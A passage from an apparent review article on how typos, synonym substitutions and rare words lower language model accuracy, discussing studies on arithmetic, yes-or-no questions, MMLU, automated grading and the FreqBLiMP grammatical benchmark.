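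The yes-or-no questions are the closest of the four tests to classification. Wrong-key typos lowered GPT-5.4's score on them by 11 points with reasoning off and 19 with it on. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, lost nothing on its own sample of 100 questions. Nothing about the two models obviously explains this difference. GPT-5.4's losses may not carry over to the newer models OpenAI has since released.

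The typos could also alter numbers, which distorts the arithmetic scores. If a swap turns 15 into 51, the problem has a different answer, and a model that solves it correctly gets no credit. Zhu and colleagues examined problems that the four small open models had solved before letters were swapped. When a swap affected a number, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% when it affected only words. MulTypo avoids numbers for this reason. Misspelled words still do real harm to small models in arithmetic, but less than the total loss suggests.

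As with BERT, the effect of a typo depends on the word it damages. Zhu and colleagues took arithmetic problems that contain an irrelevant sentence and swapped letters either in that sentence or in the part needed for the answer. Typos in the needed part lowered accuracy by 21 points. Typos in the irrelevant sentence lowered it by 2.5 points, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

### Repairing the text for a larger model

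Better input vectors might help larger models that still lose accuracy on misspelled text. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of this idea on arithmetic problems with Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the input embeddings of damaged pieces with the most similar ones from the correctly spelled text. About three replacements per problem raised accuracy from 42% to 52%, compared with 80% on clean text. This recovered only 26% of the lost accuracy, even though the method had access to the right answer.

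One reason may be that the replacements left the extra pieces in place, so the model still spread its attention over the wrong sequence. In a further experiment, Zhu and colleagues restored the embeddings, the attention pattern or both. Restoring only the embeddings clearly helped one of four models. Restoring only the attention pattern made three of them worse, because the model then attended to the right positions while their content was still wrong. Restoring both recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three models. BERTRAM can also remove the extra positions by replacing all of a word's pieces with a single vector, but this experiment didn't include such a method.

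Zhu and colleagues recovered all of the lost accuracy by putting back the correct word's own tokens, as they had to, since this made the text identical to the original. The practical difficulty is working out which word the writer meant. Their automatic corrector, which chose the closest word in a vocabulary, recovered the original 67% to 70% of the time and didn't clearly improve accuracy in any of eight tests. A wrong correction can be worse than the typo because it gives the model an ordinary word with no sign of an error.

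Rewriting by a language model was no more reliable. When Llama 3.1 8B corrected its own input first, its accuracy on yes-or-no questions about passages with wrong-key errors fell from 73% to 13%, because it rewrote content that the questions depended on. Rewriting by Llama 3.3 70B recovered all of the lost accuracy on those questions, but none on the same questions with swapped letters, and none on arithmetic with either kind of error. Each test had only 100 items. Arithmetic is also a hard case for rewriting, because no rewriter can recover a number that a typo has turned into another number.

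### Synonyms in 23 models

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, tested how synonyms affect 23 models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three of their tests involve answering questions. They had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite each item, instructing it to replace words with synonyms while keeping the meaning and technical terms.

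Changing the words lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, by an average of 7.7 points. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a passage, they lost 3.4 F1 points out of 100. On AMEGA, which requires written answers about medical cases, they lost 1.25 points out of 50. Changing the word order and grammar instead lowered scores less on every test, and by only 1.6 points on MMLU.

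Kostić and colleagues conclude that larger models are less robust on MMLU, because they lost more points. But a model that mostly guesses has few points to lose. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%, and a fairer measure is

share lost = points lost / (original accuracy − 25%)

The table applies it to nine of the models.

| Model | Original accuracy | Points lost | Share lost |
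|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.9% | 8.8 | 15% |

By this measure, size makes almost no difference among the Gemma models, and the largest Llama model loses somewhat less than the smaller ones. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less even when the loss is counted in points.

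Some of the loss on MMLU may come from the rewritten questions rather than the models. In one example, the answer to a question about Abraham Maslow is "hierarchy of needs", the established name of his theory. The rewritten version changes this to "ladder of necessities", and changes the technical term "expectancy-value" to "anticipation-benefit". A student who knew the theory might hesitate too. Kostić and colleagues report no check by human readers, so we don't know how much a person's score would drop.

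The example also shows that the substitutes need not be rare. "Ladder" and "necessities" are ordinary words, and a better vector for either would not help a model recognize the phrase as the name of a theory. The models may also have seen the original questions during training, in which case any rewording removes an unfair advantage.

### Synonyms in automated grading

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used Qwen 2.5 72B, an open model from 2024, to classify students' short answers to science questions by grade, given a reference answer and written guidelines. On unaltered answers, its grade matched the human grade 76% of the time when there were two possible grades and 57% when there were five.

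Deng and colleagues then altered the students' answers in several ways. Random synonyms did the most harm, more than typos or scanning errors, while paraphrasing had almost no effect or slightly improved the results. Paraphrasing also changes the words, so unfamiliar wording alone can't explain the harm. More likely, a program that picks synonyms one word at a time often picks bad ones. Deng and colleagues found substitutions that had changed an answer's meaning or broken its grammar, so it may be correct to mark such answers wrong.

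Both studies therefore have the weakness that Hauser and colleagues found in tests of BERT. The two studies show that replacing words still lowers the scores of much larger models, but they don't show how often those models fail to recognise a true synonym.

### Rare words in grammatical tests

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) isolates rarity better because it uses the same grammatical constructions with common and rare words. It consists of generated sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book". A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The pairs cover 67 types of contrast, with 1,000 pairs per type at each of three levels of word frequency.

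White and Arase's very rare words and Schick and Schütze's rare synonyms are of roughly similar rarity. White and Arase measure frequency on the Zipf scale, where 3 means one occurrence per million words and each further point means ten times as many. Their common words lie between 3.5 and 5.5, and their very rare ones between 1.2 and 2.2. The median very rare word, at 1.85, occurs about 71 times per billion words. Schick and Schütze's cut-off for rare synonyms is 100 occurrences in about 1.8 billion words, or about 56 per billion.

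Seven base models were 0.6 to 2.6 points less accurate with very rare words than with common ones, where they averaged about 77%. The models came from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families and had about 4 to 72 billion parameters. The loss shrank with size in the Llama family but grew in the Qwen and Gemma families, so larger models were not consistently more robust.

The losses are probably small because even a rare word appears many times in a large enough body of text. A word that occurs 71 times per billion words would appear about 230 times in BERT's pretraining text. Altıntaş and colleagues note that Gemma 2 2B, a small model by current standards, trained on 2 trillion tokens. The same word would appear roughly 100,000 times in that much English text.

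Losses on some contrasts are also much larger than the average. Many contrasts can be judged without knowing the rare word. For example, "these" needs a plural noun, and an "s" at the end is usually enough to identify one. Other contrasts depend on the particular word. To see that "These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman" is grammatical and the same sentence with "lolled" is not, a reader has to know that people lug things but don't loll them.

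White and Arase also asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable. Six base models averaged 91.4% accuracy on one set of such passive sentences with common words, and 15.1 points less with very rare ones. Accuracy fell by as much as 17.9 points on sentences where the right choice depends on a noun's gender, such as those pairing "bhikkhuni" (a Buddhist nun) with "herself". With rare words, accuracy rose on some contrasts that depend on visible word endings, perhaps because common words have misleading associations.

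These larger losses are more relevant to text classification, because a label often depends on what a particular word means but seldom on whether a noun is plural. The size of the loss doesn't carry over to classification, though, because knowing how a verb behaves in a sentence isn't the same as knowing whether it expresses praise.

People also find these sentences hard. White and Arase had three native speakers judge 720 pairs, mostly from contrasts on which the models' accuracy had fallen. On those contrasts, the speakers couldn't decide on 15.6% of the pairs with common words and 32.5% of those with very rare ones. Among the pairs they did decide, their accuracy fell from 97.7% to 87.7%, so they chose correctly on only about 59% of all the very rare pairs. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two speakers chose the intended sentence, the models' average loss on these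 contrasts fell from 6.7 points to 4.2, which means more than a third of the loss came from doubtful items. These results make it more likely that careful readers would also score well below 100% on the rarified datasets.

*FreqBLiMP* relies on general estimates of word frequency, which may not match what a given model saw in training. LongTail-Swap, a 2025 benchmark by Algayres and colleagues, instead uses word counts from the model's own training text. It also swaps words between paired sentences, but it tests how a model handles a rare word's meaning as well as its grammar. Because the counts come from the training text, a test of this kind can show how many examples a model needs before it uses a word correctly.
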